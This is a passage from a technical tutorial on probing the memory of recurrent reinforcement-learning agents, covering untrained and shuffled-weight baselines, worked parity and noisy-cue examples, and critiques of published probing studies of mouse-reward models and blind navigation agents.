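The gap between trained and untrained networks also depends on which vectors the probe reads. Chrupała, Higy and Alishahi (2020), in *Analyzing analytical methods*, probed speech models for phonemes, the distinct sounds of a language. In every layer of a recurrent model trained to match spoken captions to pictures, a probe on single time steps scored nearly as well when the model had random weights as when it had trained ones. When the probe instead read activations averaged over the whole utterance, it scored clearly higher on the trained model from the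 first recurrent layer on.

Chrupała and colleagues attribute the high single-step scores to the fact that a recurrent layer, even with random weights, combines the current input with its own previous activations, so each layer adds some local context. A random transformer combines all time steps at once, and its scores did not improve with depth. Averaging over time pushed the random networks' activations towards zero, leaving little information for the probe to use. The larger gap between trained and random networks on averages therefore partly reflects what averaging does to random activations, and an agent never acts on an average of its memory over an episode. It makes sense to use averages as a supplement, as they recommend, and to base claims about what an agent encodes at a given moment on single steps.

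### Building the untrained baseline

The untrained network should have the same architecture and width as the agent, since both the random-feature argument and the probe's capacity depend on width. The probe should read the same vectors from both networks, including the hidden state and the cell state if the agent uses an LSTM. If the agent has layers that process its observations before the recurrent part, the researcher has to decide whether to randomise them too. Randomising only the recurrent part isolates what training did to the memory, while randomising everything measures the effect of all the training. The two results can differ a lot for an agent that works from images.

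The untrained network should receive the trained agent's recorded observations and actions instead of acting for itself. An agent that chooses among four directions at random needs 5,100 steps on average to reach the end of a corridor of length 50, so an untrained network acting for itself would almost never see the crossroads. The probe results would then reflect differences in the histories as well as in the networks. The recorded actions can reveal the hidden variable, for example when an agent heads for the treasure, but both networks then receive the same information.

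The untrained network should be probed at several initial weight scales. For a simple recurrent network, the researcher can multiply the recurrent weight matrix W by several constants so that its spectral radius runs from about 0.5 to 1.5. For an LSTM, the forget-gate bias can run from 0 to 4. Comparing the trained agent's score with the score at its actual starting weights shows what training changed. The best score in the sweep, chosen on validation episodes, shows how well a tuned reservoir can do without any learning in the recurrent weights. The trained agent should beat that score to support a claim that it *had* to learn something. Zhang and Bowman tested only one scale, with weights drawn between −0.1 and 0.1 and all biases at zero. At that setting an LSTM's memory of past inputs fades quickly, so a different initialisation might have narrowed the gaps they found between trained and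 untrained networks.

The comparison needs several random networks and several trained agents, because results vary from one random network to another and one trained agent is also too few. If training makes no difference, the chance that all three of three trained agents outscore all three of three random networks is 1 in 20. With five of each, the chance of the same complete separation is 1 in 252.

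Finally, the probe needs refitting and retuning for each network, just as it does for the raw history. Kutluozen and colleagues found that activations in the random version of DINOv3 had 14 to 29 times less variance than in the trained version. A fixed penalty therefore constrained the probe much more on the random network, whose R² on SVG-World was 0.33. When they chose the penalty by cross-validation, the random network's R² doubled to 0.66 and the trained network's rose from 0.88 to 0.91, so the fixed penalty had caused over half of the original gap.

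### Shuffled weights, other tasks and checkpoints

An untrained network differs from a trained one in many ways, and other comparison networks can narrow down which of them matters. One option is to shuffle the trained weights within each matrix and each bias vector separately, which preserves their sizes but destroys their arrangement. Suppose training raised an LSTM's forget-gate biases from 1 to 4, so that much more of the cue survives the corridor. The shuffled network keeps the raised biases. If the trained network beats the random one but not the shuffled one, the most likely explanation is that training gave it a longer memory, without more specific computation. The test is imperfect because trained weights can also jointly preserve one particular signal, and shuffling destroys that kind of memory too.

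Another option is a network trained on a different task. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, shows how much the choice of task matters. A language model wrote ordinary-looking text while Jerpelea pushed its activations in one of eight directions at every token (a word or part of a word). The active direction, which was the hidden variable, stayed the same with probability 0.95 at each token and otherwise moved to one of its two neighbours on a ring. Because Jerpelea knew these rules and the writer's probabilities, Jerpelea could compute the exact belief over the eight directions. A smaller language model then trained from scratch on about 102 million tokens of this text, and a linear probe recovered the belief from its activations with an R² of 0.49.

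Jerpelea compared this model with two others. The first was trained on text from the same writer without any pushing and had a low R². Its probe still guessed the active direction better than chance, probably because the eight directions correspond to features of ordinary text. The second was trained on text with the same eight directions and the same probability of staying put, but each change could lead to any of the other seven. It reached 0.41 when tested on the ring text.

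If the unpushed text had been the only comparison, nearly the whole score would have looked like knowledge of the ring. The difference from the closer control is 0.08. This difference disappears, as it should, before the first change of direction, when knowing the ring doesn't help. However, Jerpelea seems to have trained only one model of each kind, so it is hard to know how much the difference would vary between training runs. The study also has no untrained network, which would have shown what the architecture contributes.

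A similar control for the T-Maze is an agent trained in a maze where the treasure is always up but the cue still varies at random. It sees the same kinds of observation and learns to walk the corridor, but it doesn't need to remember the cue. If a probe decodes the cue equally well from both agents' memories on the same recorded histories, the original agent's need for the cue doesn't explain why its memory contains it. The control must have learned its own task well. Zhang and Bowman's LSTMs that learned to reproduce their input scored below the untrained ones when the probe had all the data, so a differently trained network can be easier to outperform than an untrained one.

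Copies of the network saved at different points in training, called *checkpoints*, show when a variable becomes readable. The copy saved before the first update is an untrained baseline with the agent's own starting weights. All the copies should process the same set of histories, so that changes in behaviour aren't mistaken for changes in memory, as they might have been in the study of foraging agents that died sooner early in training. A score that rises with reward suggests that the variable matters for the task, but both can also rise because training lengthens the network's memory in general.

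### Reading the gap between trained and untrained

A gap that holds across seeds, weight scales and retuned probes means that training made the variable easier for that kind of probe to read on those histories, not that the network computes the variable. In the T-Maze, training that changed the factor per step from 0.9 to 0.95 would raise the probe's accuracy from 60% to nearly 100%, but the network would still only be storing a cue. The raw-history baseline would reveal this, because a probe on the full history also reads the layout perfectly. Both Wijmans and colleagues and Hennig and colleagues compared trained networks with random ones, but neither comparison replaces a probe on the history.

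A small gap in probe accuracy between the trained and untrained networks is even easier to misread, because an agent can learn to act on a cue that random recurrent weights happen to retain. If those weights stay frozen and training adjusts only the layer that chooses actions, the hidden state for any given history never changes, so the gap is exactly zero. But erasing the cue from the hidden state would still leave the agent guessing which way to turn at the crossroads.

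Grezes reports Schiller and Steil's observation that even when training adjusts all the weights of a recurrent network, the output layer changes most and the inner weights change slowly. Most of an agent's skill could therefore come from a better readout of a memory that was already good enough before training.

The gap can also be small because both scores are near their ceiling. On 3D Shapes, for example, the random and trained vision models both score 0.96. A longer corridor or more noise on the recorded memory can separate such scores, provided the trained agent can still solve the harder task. When the scores match, the two networks may still differ in how much of their activity the variable accounts for, which reverse predictivity estimates. A trained agent can even score lower than a random network on a variable it uses, if it keeps only a rough version that is enough for its choices.

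## A worked example: a fixed hidden variable and a parity variable

Two tasks small enough to solve by hand show what each control can establish. In both, the agent makes three observations, each coded as +1 or −1, so there are eight possible histories. In Task A, the hidden variable never changes and the observations are unreliable evidence about it. In Task B, the observations are exact, but the hidden variable changes with them. A linear probe on the raw history gives the best possible estimate of the hidden variable in Task A and no information about it in Task B.

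### Task A: a hidden bit that stays fixed

A hidden bit is +1 or −1 with equal chance, and each observation x matches it with probability 0.8. This is the T-Maze with three noisy cues in other words, so the log-odds are again a weighted sum, and each weight is the natural logarithm of 4, or 1.386:

log-odds of +1 = 1.386 · (x₁ + x₂ + x₃)

| Sum of the observations | Histories with this sum | How often it occurs | Log-odds | Belief in +1 |
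|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 26% | 4.159 | 0.985 |
| 1 | 3 | 24% | 1.386 | 0.8 |
| −1 | 3 | 24% | −1.386 | 0.2 |
| −3 | 1 | 26% | −4.159 | 0.015 |

A linear probe on the raw history therefore outputs the exact belief and reaches the ceiling of 89.6% accuracy. If the researcher scores the probe by R², the target should be the log-odds. A probe that predicts the probability directly as a weighted sum reaches an R² of only 0.95, because a weighted sum can't reproduce the way the belief flattens near 0 and 1.

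Now take an untrained memory with three units. Each unit is a *leaky sum*, which multiplies its old value by a fixed decay and adds the new observation. With decays of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the units hold these values after three observations:

- m₁ = 0.81x₁ + 0.9x₂ + x₃
- m₂ = 0.36x₁ + 0.6x₂ + x₃
- m₃ = 0.09x₁ + 0.3x₂ + x₃

None of the units holds the plain sum, but a weighted combination of them does. The weights 14/9, −7/9 and 2/9 work:

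- for x₁: 14/9 · 0.81 − 7/9 · 0.36 + 2/9 · 0.09 = 1.26 − 0.28 + 0.02 = 1
- for x₂: 14/9 · 0.9 − 7/9 · 0.6 + 2/9 · 0.3 = 1.4 − 0.467 + 0.067 = 1
- for x₃: 14/9 − 7/9 + 2/9 = 1

Multiplying the three weights by 1.386 gives a linear probe that reads the exact belief from an untrained memory. This works for any three different decays, because the three equations in three unknowns then have exactly one solution. The same method recovers each observation separately, so the memory is the history in different coordinates.

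Leaky sums can also serve as an agent's memory. In *Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Memory Traces*, Eberhard, Muehlebach and Vernade (2025) proposed exponential moving averages of past observations as a compact substitute for a long window. These averages are leaky sums up to a constant factor. They proved that in certain environments an agent needs much less data to learn from the averages than from a window.

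Suppose training does change the network, so that one unit has a decay of 1 and holds the plain sum. A linear probe on this trained memory is right 89.6% of the time, the same as on the untrained memory and on the raw history. Adding the trained memory to the history doesn't improve the probe's predictions, so the memory's conditional score is zero. For numerical targets this score is the gain in R² (*How High Is 0.6?*, 2026). That paper divides the gain by the *headroom*, the distance between a floor and a ceiling. If the floor is the linear probe's score on the history and the ceiling is the ideal observer's, both scores are 1 in Task A and the headroom is zero. No agent could pass the test, however well it had learned, so a researcher can tell that Task A is the wrong task before training an agent.

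### Why a linear memory can hold the belief

The tie in Task A follows from the way the belief changes over time. Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*, write the update for a vector w that holds one unnormalised log-probability for each state:

w_new = log(T · exp(w)) + log-likelihood of the new observation

T is the matrix of transition probabilities. The logarithm and the exponential usually don't cancel, because T mixes the probabilities of different states before the logarithm applies. They do cancel if T leaves every state where it is or only swaps states around, since exp(w) then has the same entries in a different order. The update becomes linear:

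w_new = T · w + log-likelihood of the new observation

In Task A, T leaves both states unchanged, so w is a running total of log-likelihoods. After the observations +1, +1 and −1, the entry for +1 is ln 0.8 + ln 0.8 + ln 0.2 = −2.056 and the entry for −1 is −3.442. Their difference, 1.386, is the log-odds in the table.

Zhao and colleagues prove that a linear recurrence can reproduce the belief whenever transitions are deterministic, meaning that each state has a single successor. If some states never recur, the part of the network that encodes the input must also receive the step number and the last few observations together. The theorem shows that such a memory exists and needs only one unit per state, but it does not show that training finds it.

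The memory of a single linear recurrent layer with a fixed matrix is a weighted sum of its encoded inputs. If the history has a separate 0-or-1 entry for every possible input at every step, the memory is a linear function of the history, so a linear probe on the full history can, with enough data, always match a linear probe on the memory. Training such an agent could therefore give its memory an advantage only over shorter windows of history or when the probe has little data.

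These networks can also be good at inference. *Linear Recurrent Networks Approximate Optimal Filtering in Hidden Markov Models* reports that purely linear recurrent networks with a softmax readout predicted sequences from processes with hidden states almost optimally. Networks trained on data did as well as hand-built ones, and the trained networks recovered a low-dimensional code for the state probabilities.

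### Retaining a sum and computing it

When the belief is a sum, retaining the evidence may not differ from computing the belief. The unit with a decay of 1 retains the evidence by adding it up, so the same operation does both. If the network has not done the addition, a linear probe can do it, and the probe's score is the same either way.

The two kinds of memory do differ in what they discard. A linear probe recovers the first observation every time from the leaky sums, but only 84% of the time from the plain sum alone, because a sum of 1 or −1 doesn't reveal which observation differed from the others. A memory that has kept the total of the evidence but lost its order has summarised the history, which is about as much as "computing" can mean here. But recovering the first observation doesn't show that an agent hasn't added up the evidence, since it may keep both the sum and the individual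 observations.

The trained and untrained memories also differ over longer episodes. Suppose the agent sees fifty cues, each correct with probability 0.55. An agent that adds them all is right about 76% of the time. The best linear probe on the three leaky sums is right about 69% of the time, because old cues have faded, leaving it about as accurate as a sum of 25 equally weighted cues. The trained memory now beats the untrained one by 7 points, but a linear probe on the full history still ties with it, because training only needed to lengthen the network's memory for this task.

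Addition is no longer exact if the hidden bit can change, for example by flipping with probability 0.1 between observations. With three observations, the log-odds are still a weighted sum, with weights of 0.68, 0.95 and 1.39, so older evidence counts for less. With four observations, the weights are 0.42, 0.60, 0.93 and 1.39, and there is a new term, −0.11 times the product of the first three observations. A linear probe can't compute that term, but it accounts for only 0.35% of the variance in the log-odds if all sixteen histories are weighted equally. An agent that carries out the exact nonlinear update could therefore look almost the same as one that keeps a leaky sum.

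Zhao and colleagues also have a theorem for this case. Their *adaptive logit filter* multiplies the old log-probabilities by 1 − δ, rearranges them if the states move in a fixed pattern, and adds δ times the new evidence. For states that stay put, this is a leaky sum. If irregular jumps have a small probability of order ε, the filter's error rate at naming the current state falls in proportion to ε · log(1/ε) as ε shrinks, the same rate as the ideal observer's. At the other extreme, when the bit is equally likely to flip or stay, past observations carry no information about its present value, so a probe on the current observation is optimal.

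They also tested the filter in a game in which an agent moves around a ring of twelve positions, sometimes slips, and sees only which of four beacons appears strongest. They built the filter from the environment's true probabilities and trained only the layers that choose actions and estimate value. These agents earned more reward than agents that learned a linear memory from scratch, even when the learned memory had 256 units and the filter had 12. A probe would find a belief-like quantity in the filter's memory, even though training did not change the filter.

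### Task B: a door that toggles

A door starts closed. At each of three steps it toggles or stays as it is, with equal chance, and the agent hears which of these happened but never sees the door. Code a toggle as −1 and no toggle as +1. The state of the door is then the product of the observations:

door = x₁ · x₂ · x₃ (+1 for closed, −1 for open)

This is a *parity* variable, because it depends only on whether the number of toggles is even or odd. The history determines it completely, yet a linear probe on the history has an R² of 0. The best weight on x₁ depends on the average of x₁ times the door's state, which equals the average of x₂ · x₃ because x₁ · x₁ is always 1. This average is zero over the eight equally likely histories, and the same holds for the other two observations, so the best linear prediction is a constant. The probe also scores 0 on the leaky sums, because they are weighted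 sums of the same three numbers.

Two details of the set-up can hide this result. A researcher who scores by accuracy may see a signal, because the rule "open if the door toggled at most once" is right for six of the eight histories, or 75%. The equal chance of toggling also matters. If μ is the average of the observations, the R² of a linear probe on the history is

R² = 3μ⁴ / (1 + μ² + μ⁴)

When the door toggles 10% of the time, μ is 0.8 and the probe's R² is 0.60. The probe does well because most histories contain at most one toggle. When the door toggles 30% of the time, R² falls to 0.06. A researcher who samples histories from an agent that seldom touches the door could therefore mistake an R² of 0.60 for evidence that the agent tracks the door.

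Now give the agent a unit p that starts at +1 and multiplies itself by each new observation:

p_new = x · p

If the door toggles, stays and toggles again, p goes from +1 to −1, stays at −1 and returns to +1. A linear probe on this unit has an R² of 1. The best linear probe on the history alone gives each state of the door a probability of ½, which leaves one bit of uncertainty. Adding the unit removes that uncertainty, so the conditional usable information, in the terms of Hewitt and colleagues, is one bit.

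A fixed linear recurrence cannot contain such a unit, because it would have to multiply observations together. A recurrence whose matrix depends on the input can contain one. Zhao and colleagues prove this for agents whose actions rearrange the states, and a toggle likewise rearranges the door's states by swapping the entries for "open" and "closed". The update is linear in the memory at every step, but what the agent hears determines which linear map applies.

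Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, studied trained networks on a task that needs this kind of update. They used records of Python sessions in which commands shuffle the values of variables and print statements occasionally reveal some of them. A swap multiplies some directions in the memory by −1, so they compared a linear recurrent network that allows negative factors (eigenvalues between −1 and 1) with one limited to factors between 0 and 1, and with a Transformer. Only the network with negative factors learned to track the variables reliably, and it kept doing so on sequences longer than those in training. The researchers traced this ability to one component in the twelfth layer. Restricting its factors to the range from 0 to 1 made the predictions much worse, while restricting any other component of that layer in the same way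 made no difference.

Siems and colleagues also show that linear updates can fail when transitions are random and observations rule out some states. The remaining probabilities then need rescaling to sum to 1, a nonlinear step that a linear memory has to postpone. In their example, half of the probability vanishes in each cycle, so the remaining values shrink from ½ to ¼ to ⅛. A 32-bit floating-point number would reach zero after about 150 cycles, and the belief would be lost.

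### How the probe and an untrained network can solve Task B

The one bit of usable information exists only for linear probes. A probe with one hidden layer can work out the door's state from the raw history. Let n be the number of toggles, which is (3 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃)/2, and let r(u) be u if u is positive and 0 otherwise. Three hidden units are enough:

open = r(n) − 2 · r(n − 1) + 2 · r(n − 2)

For n = 0, 1, 2 and 3, this gives 0, 1, 0 and 1. The same probe works on the leaky sums, since they contain n. With a two-layer probe, the history, the untrained memory and the parity unit all score 1, but for the history and the untrained memory, the probe computes the parity itself.

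An untrained network can also solve Task B for a linear probe, if it has any nonlinearity. Add to the leaky sums one unit that applies tanh to their total, without any training. Over the eight histories, this unit equals

tanh(m₁ + m₂ + m₃) = 0.26x₁ + 0.27x₂ + 0.73x₃ − 0.26x₁x₂x₃

The last term is proportional to the door's state. A linear probe can use the leaky sums to subtract the other terms, then multiply what is left by −3.83 to recover the state exactly. This is the mechanism of Kutluozen and colleagues with a single random feature. A researcher who used only the linear leaky sums as the untrained baseline would report a gap of 1.0 in R² and attribute it to training, but adding the untrained tanh unit to the baseline eliminates the gap.

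The tie occurs because the history is short. The units here have no bias terms, so each is a combination of products of odd numbers of observations. With three observations there are four such products, and with ten there are 512. A memory with random weights needs about that many units to reliably isolate the relevant product, while a trained network still needs only one. Longer episodes are therefore a better test of whether a network learned to track the door.

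### Random labels for eight histories

A control task for either example gives each of the eight histories a fixed random label. There are 256 ways to do this.

As with the three noisy cues, a linear probe on the raw history can fit 104 of them. The eight histories lie at the corners of a cube, and a plane can separate the two labels only in those cases. OEIS's *Number of threshold functions of n or fewer variables* lists this count. The leaky sums give the same 104 because they are an invertible linear map of the history, and such a map doesn't change which points a plane can separate. Adding more leaky sums wouldn't help, since the eight points would still lie in a three-dimensional subspace.

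The cube is a somewhat unfavourable case for the probe. *Brains and pseudorandom generators* proves a general limit on the number of labellings that a linear probe can fit for m points in n dimensions:

at most 2 · [C(m − 1, 0) + C(m − 1, 1) + … + C(m − 1, n)]

C(m − 1, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from m − 1. For eight points in three dimensions the limit is 128, and points reach it if they are in *general position*, meaning that no four lie in one plane. The cube's corners fall short because each face contains four of them. Häberle and Bölcskei (2026), in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, prove that such coincidences always lower the count, and give bounds of 58 and 128 for the cube. The limit rises to 198 in four dimensions and 254 in six. In seven dimensions it is 256, so a linear probe can fit every labelling of eight points in general position.

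| Input to the linear probe | R² in Task A (log-odds) | R² in Task B | Random labellings it can fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw history | 1 | 0 | 104 |
| Three leaky sums | 1 | 0 | 104 |
| Plain sum only | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| Parity unit only | 0.23 | 1 | 4 |
| Leaky sums and one untrained tanh unit | 1 | 1 | 146 |
| Untrained memory with seven or more dimensions, in general position | 1 | 1 | 256 |

In Task B, a linear probe on the parity unit alone predicts the door with 100% accuracy and random labels with 68.75% accuracy on average. Its selectivity, the difference between the two, is 31.25 points. On the wide untrained memory, both accuracies are 100%, so selectivity is zero. A trained agent with 256 units would probably also spread the eight histories over seven or more dimensions, whether or not one of its units tracked the door. Its selectivity would then also be zero, so the control would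 not distinguish the trained network from the untrained one.

In Task A, even the exact belief predicts the hidden bit only 89.6% of the time because the observations are noisy, whereas each history's random label is fixed. If histories are weighted by how often they occur in the task and the researcher picks the most accurate linear rule for each labelling, accuracy on random labels averages 94.4%. A probe that outputs the exact belief would then have a selectivity of −4.8 points. Using the more likely value of the bit as the real label removes the noise and raises the probe's real accuracy to 100%.

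Longer histories make the control more informative for the raw-history probe. According to OEIS, 1,882 of the 65,536 possible labellings (2.9%) are separable for four observations, and 94,572 of about 4.3 billion for five. For the memory probe, how informative the control is depends on the memory's width. If the memory states are in general position, the probe needs 2ⁿ − 1 dimensions to fit every labelling of the histories of n binary observations, so 256 units can be enough for histories of up to eight observations.

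A more demanding check is to train the probe on seven of the eight histories in Task B and have it predict the door for the eighth. On the parity unit, these seven examples determine the answer, because the unit has only two values and the probe has seen both. A probe on the wide untrained memory can fit all seven perfectly and still predict either door for the eighth, which Häberle and Bölcskei call ambiguous generalisation. The prediction then depends on the probe's weight decay and on how large the relevant direction is in the memory, so a strong, dedicated parity unit has an advantage that training accuracy alone would not reveal.

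## Three studies that compared trained agents with controls

Lambrechts and colleagues (August 2022), Wijmans and colleagues (January 2023) and Hennig and colleagues (September 2023) describe their tasks in enough detail for a reader to check what their controls rule out. Each study found that training increased what a decoder could recover from a network's memory. None of them probed the raw history, but a reader can sometimes estimate roughly what that baseline would have shown from the published details.

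### Predicting reward after an odour

Hennig and colleagues modelled experiments in which mice smell an odour and then usually receive a drop of liquid. They divided time into 200-millisecond steps. The reward arrives 6 to 14 steps after the odour, most often after 10. At least ten more steps pass before the next odour, which then has a 1/8 chance of arriving at each step. A reward follows every odour in Task 1 and 90% of odours in Task 2.

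The hidden variable is the stage of the trial. It has 25 possible values, 14 for the steps after an odour and 11 for the gap between trials, so the belief is a list of 25 probabilities. In Task 1, the number of steps since the last odour or reward determines the stage exactly. In Task 2, an odour is followed by a reward with probability 0.9. After ten steps without a reward, the probability that one is still coming has dropped to 0.79, and after fourteen steps it is zero.

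The networks were gated recurrent units (GRUs), a simpler relative of the LSTM, with 50 units each. At every step, a network received one number for the odour and one for the reward. It then estimated the *value*, which is the total future reward to expect, with later rewards counting for less. Training adjusted the weights to shrink the reward prediction error:

δ_t = r_t + γ · V_{t+1} − V_t

Here r is the reward, V is the estimated value and γ = 0.93 is the discount per step. The networks never received the belief or the stage.

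Hennig and colleagues compared the twelve networks they trained for each task with a model that calculates the exact belief and estimates value as a weighted sum of that belief's 25 probabilities. After training, the networks made almost the same prediction errors as this model. The errors also followed a pattern that earlier experiments found in the dopamine neurons of mice. Later rewards cause smaller errors in Task 1, because waiting makes the reward more certain, and larger errors in Task 2, because waiting makes it less certain.

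The probe was a linear map from the 50 units to the 25 probabilities. The table gives its average R² on new trials, with standard errors of at most 0.02:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Task 2 | 0.41 | 0.67 |

The gain does not follow trivially from the training target, since the value is one number per step and the belief has 25. A second probe, a linear classifier that predicted the current stage, gave a similar result. Its log-likelihood on the trained networks came close to that of the exact belief, which is the upper limit.

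The timings of Task 1 allow an estimate of how well a linear probe on the raw history would do. Suppose the probe receives the odours and rewards of the last 14 steps, which is 28 inputs. Up to five steps after an odour, no reward can have arrived yet, so a single input identifies the stage. A single input is also enough up to nine steps after a reward. Between 6 and 13 steps after an odour, however, the probe needs to detect "an odour, and no reward since", which a weighted sum can't do exactly.

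Even a crude probe reaches an R² of 0.90 here. Whether or not the reward has arrived, it outputs the share of trials in which the reward is still to come at that point. Its squared error, summed over the 25 probabilities, averages 0.085 per step, while the variance of the belief is 0.894. The best linear probe on these inputs must do at least as well.

In Task 1, therefore, the belief is easier to read from a plain record of the last 2.8 seconds of observations than from the trained memory, which scored 0.61. Training did make the belief easier to read from the memory than it was with the starting weights. The same window would probably do well in Task 2, because the belief there still depends mainly on how long ago the last odour and reward came.

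Hennig and colleagues also trained networks with 2, 5, 10, 20 and 100 units. The two-unit networks had a low R² partly because a linear probe on two units can vary its predictions along only two directions in a space of 25 probabilities. In Task 1, no two directions account for more than about 28% of the belief's variance, so a two-unit network cannot exceed an R² of about 0.28, whatever it has learned.

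### How long an odour lasts

The untrained scores of 0.38 and 0.41 depend on the default starting weights. Hennig and colleagues showed this by building networks whose recurrent weights were a random rotation multiplied by a constant, the *gain*, and training only the output weights. A larger gain makes the network's response to an odour last longer. For a range of gains, these networks estimated value nearly as well as the fully trained ones, and linear probes could recover both the beliefs and the stages from them, as reservoir theory predicts.

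The two kinds of network did differ in how their activity changed over time. When no odour or reward arrives for long enough, the belief settles on "between trials" and stays there, because the chance of an odour is then the same at every step. In Task 2, this takes about 15 steps after an odour that brings no reward, and about 10 steps (the shortest possible gap between trials) after a reward.

To test whether a network behaves in the same way, the researchers:

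1. Let it run without input until its activity stops changing.
2. Give it a single odour, and then nothing.
3. Count the steps until the squared distance between its activity and the resting point is below 0.001. They call this number the network's *odour memory*.
4. Repeat the procedure with a single reward, which gives the *reward memory*.

Odour memory and reward memory are both durations, not memory vectors. If the network's activity behaves like the belief, its odour memory should be longer.

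All the trained networks measured passed this test in both tasks, but the untrained networks did not. Untrained networks with a gain of 1.9, which were among the best at estimating value, took around 200 steps (40 seconds) to settle after an odour and almost exactly as long after a reward. A trial lasts about 28 steps on average, so traces of several past trials overlap in these networks, though a linear probe can still extract the belief.

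The untrained networks fail because of how they are initialized. Odour and reward both enter as the number 1, through weights drawn from the same distribution, so swapping the two labels would not change the set of possible networks. One random network may settle more slowly after an odour and another after a reward, but on average there is no difference. Training breaks this symmetry because expected future reward keeps changing for up to 14 steps after an odour but only 10 after a reward. If each network were equally likely to pass or fail, all twelve Task 2 networks would pass by chance once in 4,096 attempts.

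The two tasks also serve as controls for each other. They have the same inputs and nearly the same timing, but every Task 1 network had a longer odour memory than every Task 2 network. In Task 1, a reward always arrives by step 14, so the networks are never trained to respond to a longer silence. Two Task 1 networks had a second resting point, in which they stayed in the "waiting for a reward" pattern indefinitely.

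This test detects training better than R² does, but it is weaker evidence of a belief than it may seem. The value changes over the same 14 and 10 steps as the belief, so a network that tracked only the value would also pass. Consistent with this, the two-unit networks passed even though the probe could recover little of the belief from them. The test shows that a network has learned the timing of its task, but not that it encodes the full belief.

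A third task hid a variable that lasts longer. The reward was 1 microlitre in some blocks of five trials and 10 in others, with no cue to indicate which. Between trials, the trained network's activity settled in a different region depending on the block. These regions stayed separate for 65 steps, the longest gap in the training data, but merged into one resting point when the network went without input for long enough. The exact belief about the block would not change however long the gap, so the network's memory followed that belief only over the range that training had covered. The block is also easy to read from the history, since the size of the last reward reveals it.

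Hennig and colleagues suggest running the same test on recordings from animals. If the cortex learns as their trained networks do, its response should last longer after odours than after rewards. If it works like a fixed random network, the response should be largely the same across tasks.

### Maps from a record of positions

Wijmans and colleagues tested blind agents on a much larger task, reaching a target in houses the agents had never entered. Each step moved an agent forward 25 centimetres or turned it by 10 degrees. The agents reached the target in 95.1% of attempts, with a *path efficiency* of 62.9%. This score is the length of the shortest route divided by the length of the route taken, averaged over attempts, with failures counted as zero. Each agent's memory held 3,072 numbers, because its LSTM had three layers of 512 units and each layer carries two vectors forward.

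For the untrained baseline, the researchers ran a network with random weights along the trained agent's path so that both received the same history. This baseline produced the 12.5% map overlap, compared with 32.5% for the trained memory. The map decoder had not seen the houses or the agent's runs through them, so the difference must come from the two memories.

The 12.5% is a poor guide to what an uninformed decoder could score. The researchers scored only cells within 2.5 metres of the agent's path. More than an eighth of these are probably open, so a decoder that marked every cell as open would beat 12.5%. But the researchers weighted blocked cells three times as heavily as open ones in training, so a decoder with little information would tend to mark cells as blocked and score close to zero. They do not report the overlap for an all-open map, which would have helped readers interpret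 both figures.

Neither the main text nor the appendices report a decoder trained on the raw history. Such a decoder could be a strong baseline here, because the agent receives its own position at every step and every place it has stood is open floor. Given the list of past positions, a decoder could draw the path on the grid and widen it a little. The decoder Wijmans and colleagues used has about 3.9 million weights in its first two layers, so it could learn to do this. It could then infer the second wall of a corridor from its training on other houses.

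The untrained network is a weak substitute for this baseline because it has to remember a long path, and networks with random weights usually lose old information. The trained agents relied on very old observations. When the researchers gave them only the most recent observations, performance kept improving until the window reached about 1,000 steps, or 89 metres of travel. Training must at least have lengthened the agents' memory, which alone might explain the gap in map accuracy.

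Some evidence suggests that the memory is more selective than a list of positions. Wijmans and colleagues trained a three-layer decoder to predict where the agent had been up to 256 steps earlier. At 100 steps back, its average error was 1.0 metre, compared with 3.2 metres for a decoder that received memories from unrelated runs. The errors were larger for positions on *excursions*, stretches of path that loop out and back. They conclude that the agent forgets its detours. Learning to do this would be useful, because detours don't help it reach the goal.

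The decoder may also contribute to this pattern. If the memory holds only vague information about the past, the decoder's best guess is a typical path, which does not loop back on itself. Errors would then be larger on excursions even if the memory had lost the same amount of information about every step. The decoder made a similar mistake when predicting the future, with large errors whenever the agent was about to turn back. Comparing excursions with equally long stretches that are equally hard to guess from the positions around them could separate the explanations.

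### The collision detector

Wijmans and colleagues compared their collision classifier, which was 98% accurate, only with random guessing at 50%, a weaker comparison than they made for the maps. If the agent collides on a minority of its steps, a classifier that always answers "no collision" would beat 50%. Turning on the spot also never causes a collision, and the agent receives its last action as an input, so a classifier that sees only that action would be a better baseline.

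The position readings also reveal collisions, since an agent that tries to move forward but barely changes position has probably hit something. The last action and two successive positions are enough to check this, so the information is in the history, and the question is whether training made it easier to read.

A linear probe on the two positions would be bad at detecting collisions. The difference between the positions is a point on a plane. For successful forward steps, these points lie on a circle with a radius of 25 centimetres, because the agent can face in any direction. In the simplest kind of collision, the agent doesn't move, so the point lies at the centre. No straight line separates the centre of a circle from all the points around it. If the classifier can detect collisions from a weighted sum of the memory's values, the network has probably already done part of the computation.

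But a network with random weights might also have detected collisions, since its nonlinear units combine the last position with the new one too. That depends largely on how well it can detect a change of 25 centimetres in coordinates that span many metres. The researchers had already built an untrained network for the maps, and running the linear classifier on it would have settled whether the agent "learned a collision sensor", as they put it.

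### Giving one agent's memory to another

Wijmans and colleagues have better evidence from an experiment in which they gave one agent's memory to another. Once the first agent had reached its target, they placed a second agent of the same design at the original starting point, set its initial memory to the first agent's final memory, and trained it to make the same trip. The second agent's path efficiency was 85.0%, compared with 62.9% for the first. It did equally well when it started at the target and had to find its way back.

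The trained memory accounts for only part of the 22-point gain. The researchers trained two sets of second agents as controls. One set started with a memory of zeros, and the other with the memory of a random network that they had moved along the same path. The two did equally well, and the second agents with the trained memory beat both by 13 points. The controls must therefore have reached about 72%, 9 points above the first agent.

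Part of this difference arises because the second agent only attempted trips that the first agent had completed. Leaving out the failures raises the first agent's efficiency to about 66%. The remaining six points or so may reflect differences in training. The fair measure of the trained memory's contribution is 13 points. The random network's memory contributed nothing, which is good evidence that training was necessary.

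The researchers also checked how the second agent saved distance. They measured how far the first agent's path strayed from the second agent's, and subtracted the distance in the other direction. The result is large when the first agent made detours that the second one skipped:

| Starting memory of the second agent | Same trip | Return trip |
|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Random network on the same path | 0.23 | 0.25 |
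| Trained agent | 0.52 | 0.51 |

The figures are in metres. They show that the trained memory helps an agent to avoid the first agent's detours.

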